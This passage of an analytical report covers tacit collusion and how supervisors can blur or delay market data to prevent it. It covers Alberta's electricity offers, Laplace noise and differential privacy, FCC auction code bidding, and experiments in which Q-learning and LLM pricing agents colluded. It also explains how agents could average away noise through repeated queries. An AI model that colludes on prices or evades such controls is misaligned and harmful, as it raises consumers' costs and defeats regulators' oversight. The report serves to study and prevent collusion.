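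Quick reactions make it harder for a cartel to sustain collusion. They leave a cheater less time to profit, but the evidence of cheating worsens faster than the temptation shrinks, because price shocks average out over a day but not over a minute. Suppose the firms decide a hundred times as often. The gain from cheating between two decisions falls to a hundredth of what it was, and so does the extra risk of a price war needed to deter it. But the chance of a false alarm at each decision falls only to about a tenth, so the firms start price wars by mistake about ten times as often. As the time between decisions approaches zero, these wars use up everything the firms gain from colluding.

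The firms also cannot agree to ignore the latest prices and judge each other only once a month. If the price has been high in the first half of the month, a firm knows that a price war is unlikely and can safely produce more. If it has been low, both firms have a reason to cut output to prevent a price war. Each expects the other to make part of that cut, so each overproduces from the start. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the model to prices that are correlated over time. Collusion still fails in that version, even though a glance at the price level can show whether firms are colluding.

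Very slow decisions are bad for a cartel too, because a cheater gains for longer before anyone can respond. Colluding firms do best with some intermediate interval between decisions. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested this in the laboratory with a repeated quantity game, varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. When price information was noisy, reacting quickly no longer helped players collude. This result is weaker than the theorem, under which quick enough reactions make collusion impossible.

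The theorem rests on three conditions:

- Information builds up gradually, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- It depends only on total supply, so nobody can tell who cheated.

The condition about sudden events is the main difference from Pearce and colleagues. In their model with frequent decisions, signals arrive as separate events. Suppose a customer occasionally reveals that a seller has offered a secret discount. That event is informative even if the period is very short, so some collusion survives even when sellers act very often. But if the events are signs of good behaviour, sellers have to punish when none arrives. Usually none arrives in a very short period, so collusion fails.

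For patient sellers, the effect of speed depends on what they can observe:

| What the sellers observe | What faster reports and reactions do |
|---|---|
| Each other's prices, without error | Help collusion, because a cheater gains for less time |
| A noisy total that changes gradually | Make collusion harder and eventually impossible |
| Occasional sudden signs of cheating | Make collusion harder, but some survives |
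| Occasional sudden signs of cooperation | Make collusion harder and eventually impossible |

A real cartel dealt with this problem by slowing its information down. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, at first agreed on a target price and watched whether the market kept to it. When prices fell, they accused each other but couldn't show who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this removed two of their conditions, since the figures covered a whole month and identified each company. Other cartels restricted the contracts their members could offer customers, which made it harder to respond to every new piece of information. The lysine case shows that a supervisor who replaces a noisy live feed with accurate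 monthly figures for each firm may be giving colluding sellers the information they need. It doesn't show that agents could arrive at such a scheme without talking, because the producers were an explicit cartel with meetings and payments.

### Alberta's ten-minute report

Delay should hurt collusion when information is both fast and exact, as it was in Alberta's electricity market. Power producers there sell through an hourly auction. They divide each plant's output into as many as seven blocks and name a price for each, from $0 to $999.99 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The system operator takes the cheapest blocks until it has met demand, and the last block taken sets the price for all of them. Between 2010 and 2015, the five largest firms controlled about two thirds of capacity. The rules allowed a firm to offer its power far above cost, provided it acted alone.

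From July 2000 until 18 May 2017, the operator published the Historical Trading Report 5 to 10 minutes after the end of each hour. It listed the price and quantity of every offer, without names. Producers could change an offer until two hours before the hour to which it applied. A firm that read the list for 5 to 6 a.m. at 6:10 a.m. could therefore respond in its offers for the hour starting at 9 a.m. In the delay formula, k was 4 and each period lasted an hour.

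The market's monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, asked outside economists whether this was wise. In *Electricity Market Data Transparency*, Baziliauskas, Sanderson and Yatchew (2011) advised it to consider delaying the offers or publishing them in price bands of, for example, $10. The economists noted that five markets in the United States waited at least 90 days before releasing such data. The economists hadn't tested whether Alberta's firms were coordinating. All the market participants that responded to the monitor's consultation wanted at least the existing level of disclosure, which they said helped them forecast prices.

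### Marked offers

In August 2013, the monitor alleged that large producers were using the report to raise prices. The list carried no names, but the monitor said some firms marked their offers so that rivals could recognise them. It gave ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 as examples but did not publish the patterns.

Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found patterns in the offers that identified particular firms with high accuracy. Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, describe two of them. From about May 2010 to August 2013, the number of cents in TransCanada's prices followed a weekly cycle. The base was 6 cents on the first of the month, 7 on the second and so on, returning to 6 on the eighth, and the firm added different multiples of 9 cents to it. Capital Power entered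 a series of high-priced offers exactly one dollar apart, but only on certain days. In the monitor's view, rivals could infer from such a pattern that the firm would keep those blocks expensive all day, so they could raise their own prices without fear of being undercut.

Brown and Eckert also mention innocent explanations, such as that a firm might want to find its own offers quickly in the public data or that an employee might be bored. But one firm's pattern stopped abruptly when the monitor announced its concerns. Brown and colleagues also found that two large firms changed their offers with the lag one would expect if they were reading the report. One of them responded differently to different rivals, which suggests that it knew whose offers it was looking at. Anonymity had given little protection, because exact prices can carry a pattern that identifies the firm.

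A firm can recognise a rival and respond to it without colluding, so Brown and Eckert asked whether each firm was doing the best it could for itself, given its rivals' offers. Using 2013 data, they simulated a firm's expected profit from its actual offers and from alternatives, allowing for uncertain demand and wind and for plant start-up costs. Both TransCanada and Capital Power could have earned more in the hourly market by changing their own offers. On days when Capital Power used its pattern, offering its plants' power at lower prices would have raised its average hourly profit by up to 18.5 percent. A firm acting alone has no reason to give up that much profit, but a cartel member does, because giving up a short-run gain helps keep the price high.

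ATCO, another large producer, used no recognisable pattern. It adjusted its offers on the days when Capital Power's pattern appeared, but in a way consistent with maximising its own profit, so it may just have taken advantage of the high prices. Brown and Eckert's test covers only profits in the hourly market, and they note that an earlier finding of this kind, for England and Wales, could also be explained by generators trying to raise prices for their hedging contracts.

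### The order and the effect on prices

Ending the report took nearly four years. The monitor wanted a version that grouped offers into price bands, and producers contested it. ABlawg (2016), a blog on Alberta law, recounts that the existing reporting was set to continue, so the monitor referred the matter to the Alberta Utilities Commission, the province's regulator. A producers' association then revived a court challenge it had put on hold.

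In May 2017 the commission ordered an end to the report. By a majority, it found that in certain conditions publication had strengthened market power and led to uncompetitive prices. It accepted that firms could use the data for signalling, but did not find that they had coordinated in any specific instance. According to Brown and colleagues, the hearing had dealt much less with coordination than with what each firm could do alone, and the monitor's evidence didn't mention the marked offers.

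The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas (2020), in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*. The commission based its order on an earlier version of their analysis. They had confidential records of when producers changed each offer during the 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015. For each hour, they reversed the price changes that producers made after the last report they could still act on, then calculated what the market price would have been. The later changes lowered the price in some hours, but on average they raised it by $2.48 per MWh, or about 4.2 percent. Over the six years, this cost consumers about $1.14 billion.

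Producers could use the list to adjust their offers within the hour. On 6 September 2011, the report for 5 to 6 a.m. showed that nobody had offered any power between $620 and $955.65. Within about 50 minutes, producers had moved 542 megawatts of their offers for 9 to 10 a.m. to prices between $920.56 and $955.01, the highest of which was 64 cents below the top of the gap. The market price for that hour was $848.80.

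This could be coordination, but a producer acting alone would also want to price just below the next offer above it. Olmstead and colleagues do not try to separate the two, so the $1.14 billion is an estimate of the report's effect on prices, whichever the cause. They also cannot see why a producer changed an offer, so they attribute every price change in the last hour before the deadline to the report, assuming that other news arriving in that hour did not push offers systematically up or down. In support, they cite a finding that producers made the vast majority of price changes before that hour, so the large firms were not leaving all their decisions to the last moment. The method also leaves out any effect of earlier reports, so the estimate could be too low.

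Brown and colleagues raise another problem with such calculations, several of which were before the commission. Producers submitted their original offers knowing that they could revise them after seeing the report. Without it, they might have asked for higher prices from the start. Olmstead and Ayres also worked for the monitor, which had sought the report's withdrawal. Comparing prices before and after May 2017 would have avoided some of these problems, but the comparison would have had to account for a government body taking control of almost 30 percent of the province's capacity from 2016.

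### Fresh information and old information

The law still requires the operator to publish every offer after 60 days, in a report that is fuller than the one the commission stopped because it identifies the firm that controls each block. Olmstead and colleagues believe this information is too old to have much effect on offers, though they say this needs more research. The delay formula gives some reason to doubt this, since in the running example 60 days is just enough to stop sellers with a daily discount factor of 0.99 and far too short for sellers with a factor of 0.999. Alberta's producers could still check each other's conduct two months later and punish it.

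Producers can no longer use the list to signal about the same day. A pattern that means "these blocks will stay expensive today" has no value tomorrow. Knowing about the gap below $955.65 was useful only while producers could still change their offers for that morning. By the next day, changes in demand, wind and plant outages might have closed the gap. Where conditions change this quickly, a delay of a day or two could remove most of the benefit of such information, whether firms use it together or separately. Australia publishes each generating unit's offers, with the firm's name, after one day, and New Zealand does so after two weeks.

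A supervisor who wants to stop agents from punishing each other needs a much longer delay. To set it, the supervisor can start by estimating how long the agents would accept losses to keep a high price, which may be years if their owners are patient. A platform that can't withhold its data for that long will have to blur the data as well as delay it.

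## How much noise to add

Both demand and monitoring can be noisy in a market. Demand is noisy when sales vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's price, such as the weather. Monitoring is noisy when a seller's information about its rivals' conduct contains errors. If sellers see only their own sales, noisy demand also makes monitoring noisy, because either a rival's secret discount or rain could have caused a bad week. But sellers who can look up each other's exact prices will spot every price cut, however much demand varies.

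A platform has little control over demand, but it can add errors to its reports. An experiment with noisy demand can guide that policy only if the noise also hid what rivals were doing.

### False alarms

Suppose the two sellers in the running example see nothing of each other except a public signal. It is bad with probability p when both keep the high price, and with probability q when one of them cheats. At the first bad signal, both start competing for good. Until then each earns 40 more per period than it would by competing, so the arrangement is worth an extra 40/(1 − δ(1 − p)) to a seller. Call this amount V. A cheater earns 90 more than it would by competing for one period, and the arrangement then survives with probability 1 − q. The high price therefore holds when

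V ≥ 90 + δ(1 − q)V,

which works out as

δ ≥ 50/(50 − 90p + 40q).

If the chance of a bad signal is 0.1 when no one cheats (p) and 0.6 after someone cheats (q), the sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.77 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.56 when they see every price cut. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, they would need a discount factor of 1.16, which is impossible because discount factors can't exceed 1. Collusion can be sustained only if a bad signal is more than 2.25 times as likely after cheating as without it.

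If punishment is permanent and p is 0.1, false alarms end the high price after ten periods on average, even when no seller cheats. Patient sellers do better with temporary price wars that are just costly enough to deter cheating. As with the daily indicator, a war has to cost each seller 100, because cheating again raises the chance of one by half. False alarms now occur in only a tenth of periods, so they cost each seller 10 per period on average. This leaves an average profit of 90 and a profit gain of 0.75.

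| Chance of a bad signal if nobody cheats (p) | Chance if one seller cheats (q) | Discount factor a permanent trigger needs | Best average profit with temporary wars, for very patient sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | None is high enough | 60, by competing |

In the last row, false alarms would cost 75 per period, nearly twice the 40 the sellers gain by colluding. Making the wars shorter or longer doesn't change this.

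The table assumes that sellers act on one signal at a time, but they can do better by pooling several, as they did with batches of late reports. Suppose three price-comparison services each publish a signal about the same prices. Each signal is as poor as the one in the last row, but their errors are independent. If the sellers start a price war only when all three signals are bad, the chance of a war is 2.7 percent when both sellers are honest and 12.5 percent when one cheats, a ratio of 4.6. A permanent trigger now works at a discount factor of 0.95, and very patient sellers can average 86. A platform that adds just enough noise to its own report can therefore fail to prevent coordination if sellers have other sources, so it has to count all the sources before deciding how much noise to add.

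### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can continue despite false alarms. Firms in their model see a noisy market price but not each other's output, as in the kind of market Sannikov and Skrzypacz later studied. As long as the price stays above a threshold, every firm limits its output. When the price falls below the threshold, they all produce at the competitive level for some time and then return to the lower output.

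If this arrangement works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know it. They have to fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could secretly produce more and let the others blame the market. Price wars that occur after a supervisor adds noise therefore don't prove that the cartel has collapsed, and they may be sustaining it. The supervisor should judge by the average price over several wars and the calm periods between them.

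In theory, adding random errors to an existing report can make collusion harder but can't make new collusive arrangements possible. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves that the range of profits players can sustain expands when their signal improves by the statistician David Blackwell's standard. Under that standard, one signal is better than another if adding random errors to it would produce the other. This is consistent with the finding that late reports may help a cartel, because delay changes when players learn something, and Kandori keeps that timing fixed.

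Some kinds of noise, however, have little effect on very patient sellers. Suppose the platform leaves out half of its signals at random. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.6, a bad signal now appears with probability 0.05 if both sellers are honest and 0.3 if one cheats. A permanent trigger then needs a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.77. But a bad signal is still six times as likely after cheating, so very patient sellers can still average 90 by fighting half as many price wars and making each one twice as costly. To lower that average, the platform has to make honest conduct look like cheating more often, which leaving out signals at random doesn't do.

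### The shape of the errors

A platform would usually add a random error to a number it publishes. Suppose the number is the market price, the error has a standard deviation of $2, and a cheating seller lowers the true price by $1. The error looks large enough to hide the cut.

If the errors are normally distributed, this noise isn't enough to stop patient sellers from colluding. The sellers can react only to reports that are at least $4 too low. These occur in 2.3 percent of periods when both are honest and 6.7 percent when one cheats, a ratio of 2.9. If they wait for a report that is $6 too low, the ratio rises to 4.6. Such reports are so rare that a price war has to cost each seller about 10,000, and the sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.997. Sellers that reprice daily and discount at 10 percent a year comfortably exceed that. Very patient sellers could average 86 despite the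 noise.

Laplace noise removes this option. Its distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, and the likelihood of an error falls by the same factor with each extra dollar. At a standard deviation of $2, that factor is 2.03, so a $1 cut can't make any report, however low, more than 2.03 times as likely. The sellers need a ratio above 2.25, so no threshold works for them, however patient they are.

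The scale of Laplace noise is its standard deviation divided by √2. In the running example, the scale has to be at least 1.23 times the price cut that the platform wants to hide. The platform only has to hide one profitable cut, because the sellers can sustain a high price only if they can deter every profitable way of cheating. If a 50-cent cut would already win most of the rival's customers, hiding that cut is enough.

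This calculation assumes that the sellers don't know which of them cheated, so they respond with a price war that lowers both their profits. If the report covered each seller separately, they could punish the suspect by letting the other seller take some of its customers. A false alarm would then mostly move profit from one to the other instead of destroying it, and patient sellers could keep colluding despite much more noise. Errors in a single market-wide figure therefore restrict collusion more than errors of the same size in a list of named prices.

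### Differential privacy and large groups

Laplace noise is a standard tool of differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists introduced in 2006 to protect individuals in published statistics. It limits how much one person's data can change the chances of any published result. Applied to a market, a report is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, whenever a single agent changes its action,

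new probability ≤ e^ε × old probability + γ

for every set of possible reports, and the same holds with old and new exchanged. (This ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate of Q-learning agents.) Smaller values mean more privacy. With Laplace noise, γ is zero, and the limit of 2.25 in the running example corresponds to an ε of 0.81.

The definition is useful for AI agents because no calculation on a private report can make it less private, however capable the model. But in the worst case, the ε values of several reports about the same action add up, so two independent reports at 0.5 each may be enough for a cartel when one was not. Over a long series, the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of reports, if we accept a small increase in γ.

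Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used this condition to show when cooperation is impossible. Their title refers to the folk theorems, which say that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to. Suppose instead that the discount factor is fixed, that every period's public signal is differentially private, and that payoffs run from 0 to 1. Pai and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, and in every period, no player could gain more than

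δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

by doing what is best for itself in that period alone. When this number is close to zero, the players are in effect competing.

A player that cheats gains at once, and loses later only if the others behave differently because of what they saw. Privacy limits how much one player's action can change what the others see, so it also limits the expected loss from any punishment. Once the gain from cheating exceeds that limit, the player does better by cheating. The theorem has a weaker version for private signals, under which players may still coordinate through signals that happen to be correlated.

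In the running example, payoffs run from 0 to 150, and cheating gains a third of that range. The theorem rules out the high price at a discount factor of 0.95 if ε + γ is below 0.0175, and at 0.99 if it is below 0.0034. These limits are far stricter than the 0.81 calculated above because the theorem covers every game and every punishment, including punishments that cost the honest players nothing, while the sellers in the example lose profit from each false alarm. A supervisor who knows the market well can use much less noise than the general guarantee requires.

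The guarantee requires less noise in larger groups. If a platform publishes the average price across n sellers, a $1 cut by one seller changes the average by $1/n. To bring ε down to 0.0175, the platform would need Laplace noise with a scale of $28.50 for two sellers but only 57 cents for a hundred. Pai and colleagues apply the theorem to a version of Green and Porter's market with many firms, where random demand acts as the noise. As the number of firms grows and the size of the demand shocks stays the same, each firm's influence on the price shrinks, and so does the scope for collusion.

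The theorem is less useful in small markets because it counts a player's own payoff as part of what that player sees. When one of two sellers cuts its price, the other loses many of its customers, and no error in the platform's report can hide that loss. Pai and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no signal can be private enough in some games. The condition suits markets in which one seller's conduct hardly affects another's profit.

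The γ term also needs care, because it allows rare but conclusive evidence. Publishing the exact prices of five randomly chosen sellers out of a hundred satisfies the definition with ε at zero and γ at 0.05. This can look like strong privacy, but it reveals with certainty any price cut in the sample. In the running example, a 5 percent detection rate without false alarms is a usable signal for patient sellers with a discount factor of 0.96.

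As Pai and colleagues note, the theorem rules out cooperative equilibria that are good for everyone along with the harmful ones.

### Noise in pooled pricing data

Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude?*, proposes that regulators require Laplace noise in the data that competing firms pool through shared pricing software. In the model, two sellers each know the baseline demand for their own product, and the software gives each a noisy estimate of the other's. Each seller uses this estimate to calculate its competitive price, so an error in the estimate causes an error in the price. The higher of the two prices becomes the cartel's target, and in every round the seller with the lower price raises it by a fixed share of the remaining gap.

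Noise pushes the two starting prices apart, so the sellers need longer to reach the same price. Zhang's formula for the number of rounds is

ln(KσL/h)/ln(1/(1 − α)),

where σ is the scale of the noise, K converts an error in estimated demand into an error in price, α is the share of the gap closed per round, and h is the gap small enough to count as agreement. L depends on the required certainty and is about 3 for 95 percent. Since σ is inside a logarithm, doubling the noise always adds the same number of rounds. If the sellers close half of the gap each time, it adds one.

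The harm to honest sellers and their customers grows much faster, in proportion to σ. Zhang also derives limits on how much noise can be added before their losses exceed a chosen amount. The following figures apply the formulas to two identical sellers, each with a baseline demand of 100. When one seller raises its price by 1, it loses one sale and the other gains half a sale. The sellers close half of the gap each round and count a difference of 0.5 as agreement. Their competitive price is 66.7.

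| Scale of the noise | Rounds by which agreement is about 95 percent likely | Profit loss that a seller exceeds at most about 5 percent of the time | Average price the sellers settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3% | 67.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 6% | 68.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 12% | 70.7 |

Quadrupling the noise buys two more rounds, which for software that reprices every hour means two hours. It also quadruples the potential loss.

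The last column, which follows from the model's rules but isn't among Zhang's results, shows a more basic problem, which is that more noise raises the final price. Without noise, these two sellers would both start at the competitive price and agree on it immediately, so there would be no overcharge to prevent. Noise makes one seller start higher than the other, and the higher price becomes the target. Zhang mentions that a cartel could aim above both starting prices and expects this to make no real difference to the analysis. The cartel could then gain even without noise, but a target based on the higher of two noisy prices would still rise with the noise.

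The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum delay, although Zhang presents it that way. The proof sets an upper limit on the chance that the sellers still disagree after a given number of rounds, then finds the round at which that limit has fallen to, say, 5 percent. The sellers have probably agreed by then, but they may agree much sooner, and if the two errors happen to be similar, they agree at once. A regulator therefore can't rely on the figure as a period of protection.

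The sellers in the model also move to the target automatically. They cannot undercut each other, so nobody has to monitor or punish anyone, and all prices are public throughout. The model therefore leaves out the temptation to cheat, which makes noise a threat to the cartel in the example with p and q. In an article for ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Zhang illustrates the proposal with petrol stations whose software reads a rival's $4 price as $3.94 or $4.02. That noise would affect monitoring and might well disrupt punishment, but the model's results are about errors in estimated demand.

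An agent can reduce the noise further by repeating its query. If it asks for the same estimate n times and gets a fresh error each time, the average of the answers has a variance of 2σ²/n. A hundred queries, which an agent can send in seconds, reduce the typical error to a tenth and shorten the delay in the table by more than three rounds. Some noise remains after any finite number of queries, so some delay remains too, as Zhang replies, but it may be only one round.

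A platform can stop agents from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by drawing the error once and giving every query the same answer. But if it keeps that error from one period to the next, agents can see exactly how much the figure has changed and so detect a price cut. The platform therefore needs to draw a new error each period and use it for everyone who asks in that period. Even then, noise hides brief cheating much better than lasting cheating, because a price cut that lasts for many periods will gradually show up in the average of the reports.

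### What learning agents did

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested Q-learning agents in Green and Porter's market, partly to find out whether hiding information would be a useful policy. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 chose how much to produce. The market price was a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus their total output. Each agent would produce 100 under competition and 75 in a perfect cartel. In the main experiment, the agents saw only the last market price. To separate the effects of noisy demand and noisy monitoring, Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which the agents saw both outputs or demand was constant. They later ran a version with five demand levels from 250 to 350. The table shows the profit gains.

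| What the agents saw of the last period | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The market price only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With two demand levels, noise lowered the profit gain by 0.13 when the agents saw only the price, and by 0.04 when they saw both outputs. The difference, 0.09, is the effect of noisy monitoring alone. The same subtraction gives about 0.18 for the wider range of demand, but this comparison is rougher because the agents in the noisier market could choose from more output levels, while the constant-demand figures stayed the same. In both cases, most of the collusion remained.

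The milder noise was unlikely to stop coordination because large-scale cheating remained visible. If one agent raised its output from 75 to 105, the price fell by 30, while a switch between demand levels moved it by only 20. The wider range of demand was a harder test, since low demand could reduce the price by more than any one agent's cheating would, but the profit gain was still 0.72.

The agents reached that outcome with a strategy close to Green and Porter's. They remembered only the last price, so they couldn't count how many periods a price war had lasted. Instead, the lower the last price, the more each agent produced. After a sudden fall, both produced much more. The price then recovered a little, so they produced slightly less in the next period, and the price war gradually ended. These price wars followed drops in demand as well as cheating. In the noisier market, the agents hardly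 reacted to changes at the upper end of the price range and responded only when the price fell a long way, much like the sellers who wait for a report that is $6 too low.

When demand was constant, agents that saw only the price colluded more than agents that saw both outputs, with a profit gain of 0.90 compared with 0.84. Under Kandori's theorem, less information can't widen the range of possible arrangements, but the theorem doesn't cover which of them learning agents will find. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the agents that saw only the price had fewer situations to learn about and that simpler strategies were easier to coordinate. A platform that replaces individual figures with an exact total might therefore help such agents collude. Noise that changed slowly had almost no effect. When each period's demand shock had a 90 percent correlation with the previous one, the profit gain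 was still about 0.86.

There is much less evidence for LLM agents. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a robustness check with pairs of the small DeepSeek model, in which random noise raised or lowered each agent's demand separately in every period. Profit gain was 0.44 without noise, 0.48 with noise of up to 15 percent, 0.45 with 35 percent and 0.46 with 50 percent. A different kind of noise, which developed over time, gave values between 0.51 and 0.55. The paper concludes that noise doesn't stop collusion and, if anything, makes it worse. The first claim is a fair reading of the results, but the second isn't well supported. Each figure is an average of 20 runs with a margin of error of at least ±0.13, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

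This check provides little evidence about information restrictions, because the noise was in demand and affected only each agent's own sales and profit. The prompt still gave each agent its competitor's exact price in every round, so the agent could see whether it had been undercut. The results also report profit gains but not prices. In other tests, the same model raised its prices while its profit gain fell, so profit gains alone don't show how the noise affected prices.

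The test a platform would need is simple to set up. It would add errors only to the competitor's price, leaving sales figures unchanged, and try several noise levels with both normal and Laplace errors. It should also vary how much history the agents see. The GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues received a hundred past periods, and an agent with that many noisy reports can work out its rival's usual price quite accurately, even if it can't be sure of the most recent one.

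## Restricting bids and hiding bidders in auctions

An auctioneer can limit what bidders express through their bids by making them choose from a short list, and can also hide who placed each bid. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sells radio spectrum to phone companies, adopted both measures after bidders had used their bids to send each other messages.

### How bidders sent messages

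The FCC sells hundreds of licences at once in a simultaneous ascending auction. Each licence covers a block of frequencies in one area. Bidders can raise the price of any licence in any round, and bidding stays open on all of them until a round passes with no new bids. In the 1990s, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round.

This format lets bidders divide the licences between them without talking. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) gives an example with two items. One bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8, and the other values them at 36 and 29. If they compete, the first wins A for 36 and the second wins B for 8. They could instead each start with the item they value most and stop once they are bidding on different items. Both start with A, but when its price reaches 8, the second bidder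 does better by switching to B, which it gets for 1. The first gets A for 8, so the seller receives 9 in total instead of 44.

With hundreds of licences, the order of bids conveys too little, so some firms used code bidding, in which the last digits of a bid name a licence. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied an auction of 1,479 licences held in 1996 and 1997. It covered 493 numbered markets. Bids were in whole dollars, so a firm could put a market's number in the last three digits at almost no cost. In one case, USWest and McLeod both wanted market 378, which was Rochester, Minnesota:

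1. Between rounds 52 and 58, the two firms outbid each other for Rochester, raising its price from $689,000 to $795,000.
2. In round 59, USWest bid $875,000 for Rochester. It also bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24.
3. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, but in round 62 it bid for Rochester again.
4. In round 64, USWest bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, which McLeod had held for $56,000.
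5. McLeod bid $69,000 to recover Marshalltown and made no further bid for Rochester, which went to USWest.

Retaliation also worked without a code. When NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, apparently as a signature. NextWave paid $256,000 more to keep Harrisburg and let NorthCoast have Canton. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 cases of retaliation, 23 with codes and 14 without. The firm that retaliated won the licence it wanted in 12 of the cases with codes and 7 of those without, so the codes seem to have added little.

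The effect on prices is harder to establish. Six firms that regularly sent such signals won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On the licences open to all bidders, they paid about $3.06 per person covered, compared with $4.41 for other firms, after allowing for differences between markets. But the government lost only an estimated $12 million to $18 million on the licences they won through visible retaliation, a small share of the more than $2 billion the auction raised. Cramton and Schwartz argue that most of the harm came from threats that nobody had to carry out, because firms that expected retaliation stayed away. That is plausible, although the six firms may have paid less for other reasons. Cramton and Schwartz also acknowledge that the evidence of intent is circumstantial, though the FCC did fine one of the six, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for the digits in its bids.

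### A fixed menu and hidden names

The FCC's first remedy was click-box bidding, in which bidders pick an amount from a menu instead of typing it. In its auctions of 2000 and 2006, the menu had nine amounts, starting with the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10 percent. A bidder would have needed at least three bids to spell out one of 493 market numbers, and any bid above the minimum would have cost it real money. But a menu doesn't prevent retaliation that needs no codes, because NorthCoast only needed to know which licences NextWave held to retaliate against it.

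Anonymous bidding removes that knowledge. In its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz, the FCC showed only the highest bid on each licence and kept all names secret until the auction ended. A firm that was outbid could no longer see who had outbid it or where to retaliate. The menu helps protect this anonymity by preventing firms from marking their bids to identify themselves, as Alberta's power producers did with their offers.

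In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo (2008) compared four large auctions held under different rules. They counted jump bids, which exceed the minimum by more than 5 percent and can be used to signal or intimidate. They also counted the times a firm raised its own winning bid, which makes little sense except as a message. In the last two auctions, they also looked for retaliation.

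| | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid amounts | Free | Menu | Menu | Menu |
| Names during the auction | Shown | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| Total bids | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bids at exactly the minimum | 51.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.97% |
| Jump bids | 1,193 (4.3%) | 203 (1.0%) | 186 (1.1%) | 10 (0.03%) |
| Firms raising their own winning bids | 567 (2.0%) | 43 (0.2%) | 12 (0.1%) | 265 (0.8%) |
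| Episodes of retaliation, strictest definition | Not counted | Not counted | 38 | 17 |
| Episodes of retaliation, broadest definition | Not counted | Not counted | 317 | 275 |

Jump bids became much rarer once the FCC introduced the menu. They nearly disappeared in 2008, but we can infer little about anonymity from this, because by then the menu had shrunk to one amount for some licences and three for others. The number of firms raising their own bids, however, went up that year.

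Retaliation is the better test of anonymity. By the strictest definition, it fell from 2.3 episodes per 1,000 bids in 2006 to 0.5 in 2008. Since bidders in 2008 couldn't see whom they were retaliating against, many of the 17 episodes that year were probably coincidences. If coincidences also produced 0.5 episodes per 1,000 bids in 2006, they would account for about 8 of that year's 38 episodes, leaving about 30 that could be real retaliation.

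Bajari and Yeo also measured how often firms bid straightforwardly, which means offering the minimum bid for the licences they most want at current prices. A firm bidding this way should switch to another set of licences only when that set has become cheaper relative to the old one. In the 1995–96 auction, a substantial share of switches failed this test in almost every round before the 93rd. In the 2008 auction, every switch passed it in most rounds after the 33rd. But a firm bidding honestly can still fail the test if it is assembling a network in which each licence makes the others more valuable.

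This evidence describes four auctions that differed in many ways. The first had no minimum opening bids and many small bidders, while much larger firms took part in the last. The FCC also limited bid withdrawals between the first and last auctions. Bajari and Yeo acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the pattern, and that firms may have found subtler ways to collude. Retaliation could also have fallen because firms got better at respecting a division of the market, since they retaliate when one breaks down.

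### Which disclosures help a cartel

*The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009), a theoretical analysis, identifies two disclosures that matter: a register of bidders that shows who is behind each account, and which account holds the current high bid.

Marshall and Marx model a cartel that agrees, before the sale of a single item, which member should win it. The winner then pays the others for holding back. Each member is tempted to win through a second account that the others don't know about, and keep the money. The cartel can prevent this if the auctioneer publishes who owns every account. Marshall and Marx prove that if ownership is secret and nobody can see which account is winning, the cartel fails to secure the full gain from collusion because it can't stop members from cheating this way.

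Keeping the register of bidders secret is not enough to prevent collusion if bidders can see which account is winning. The other members of a bidding ring then keep bidding until the leader is an account they recognise, so a member gains nothing by using a secret account. This makes an ascending auction that shows the leading account easier to rig than a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Marshall and Marx advise auctioneers to hide both the register and the leader.

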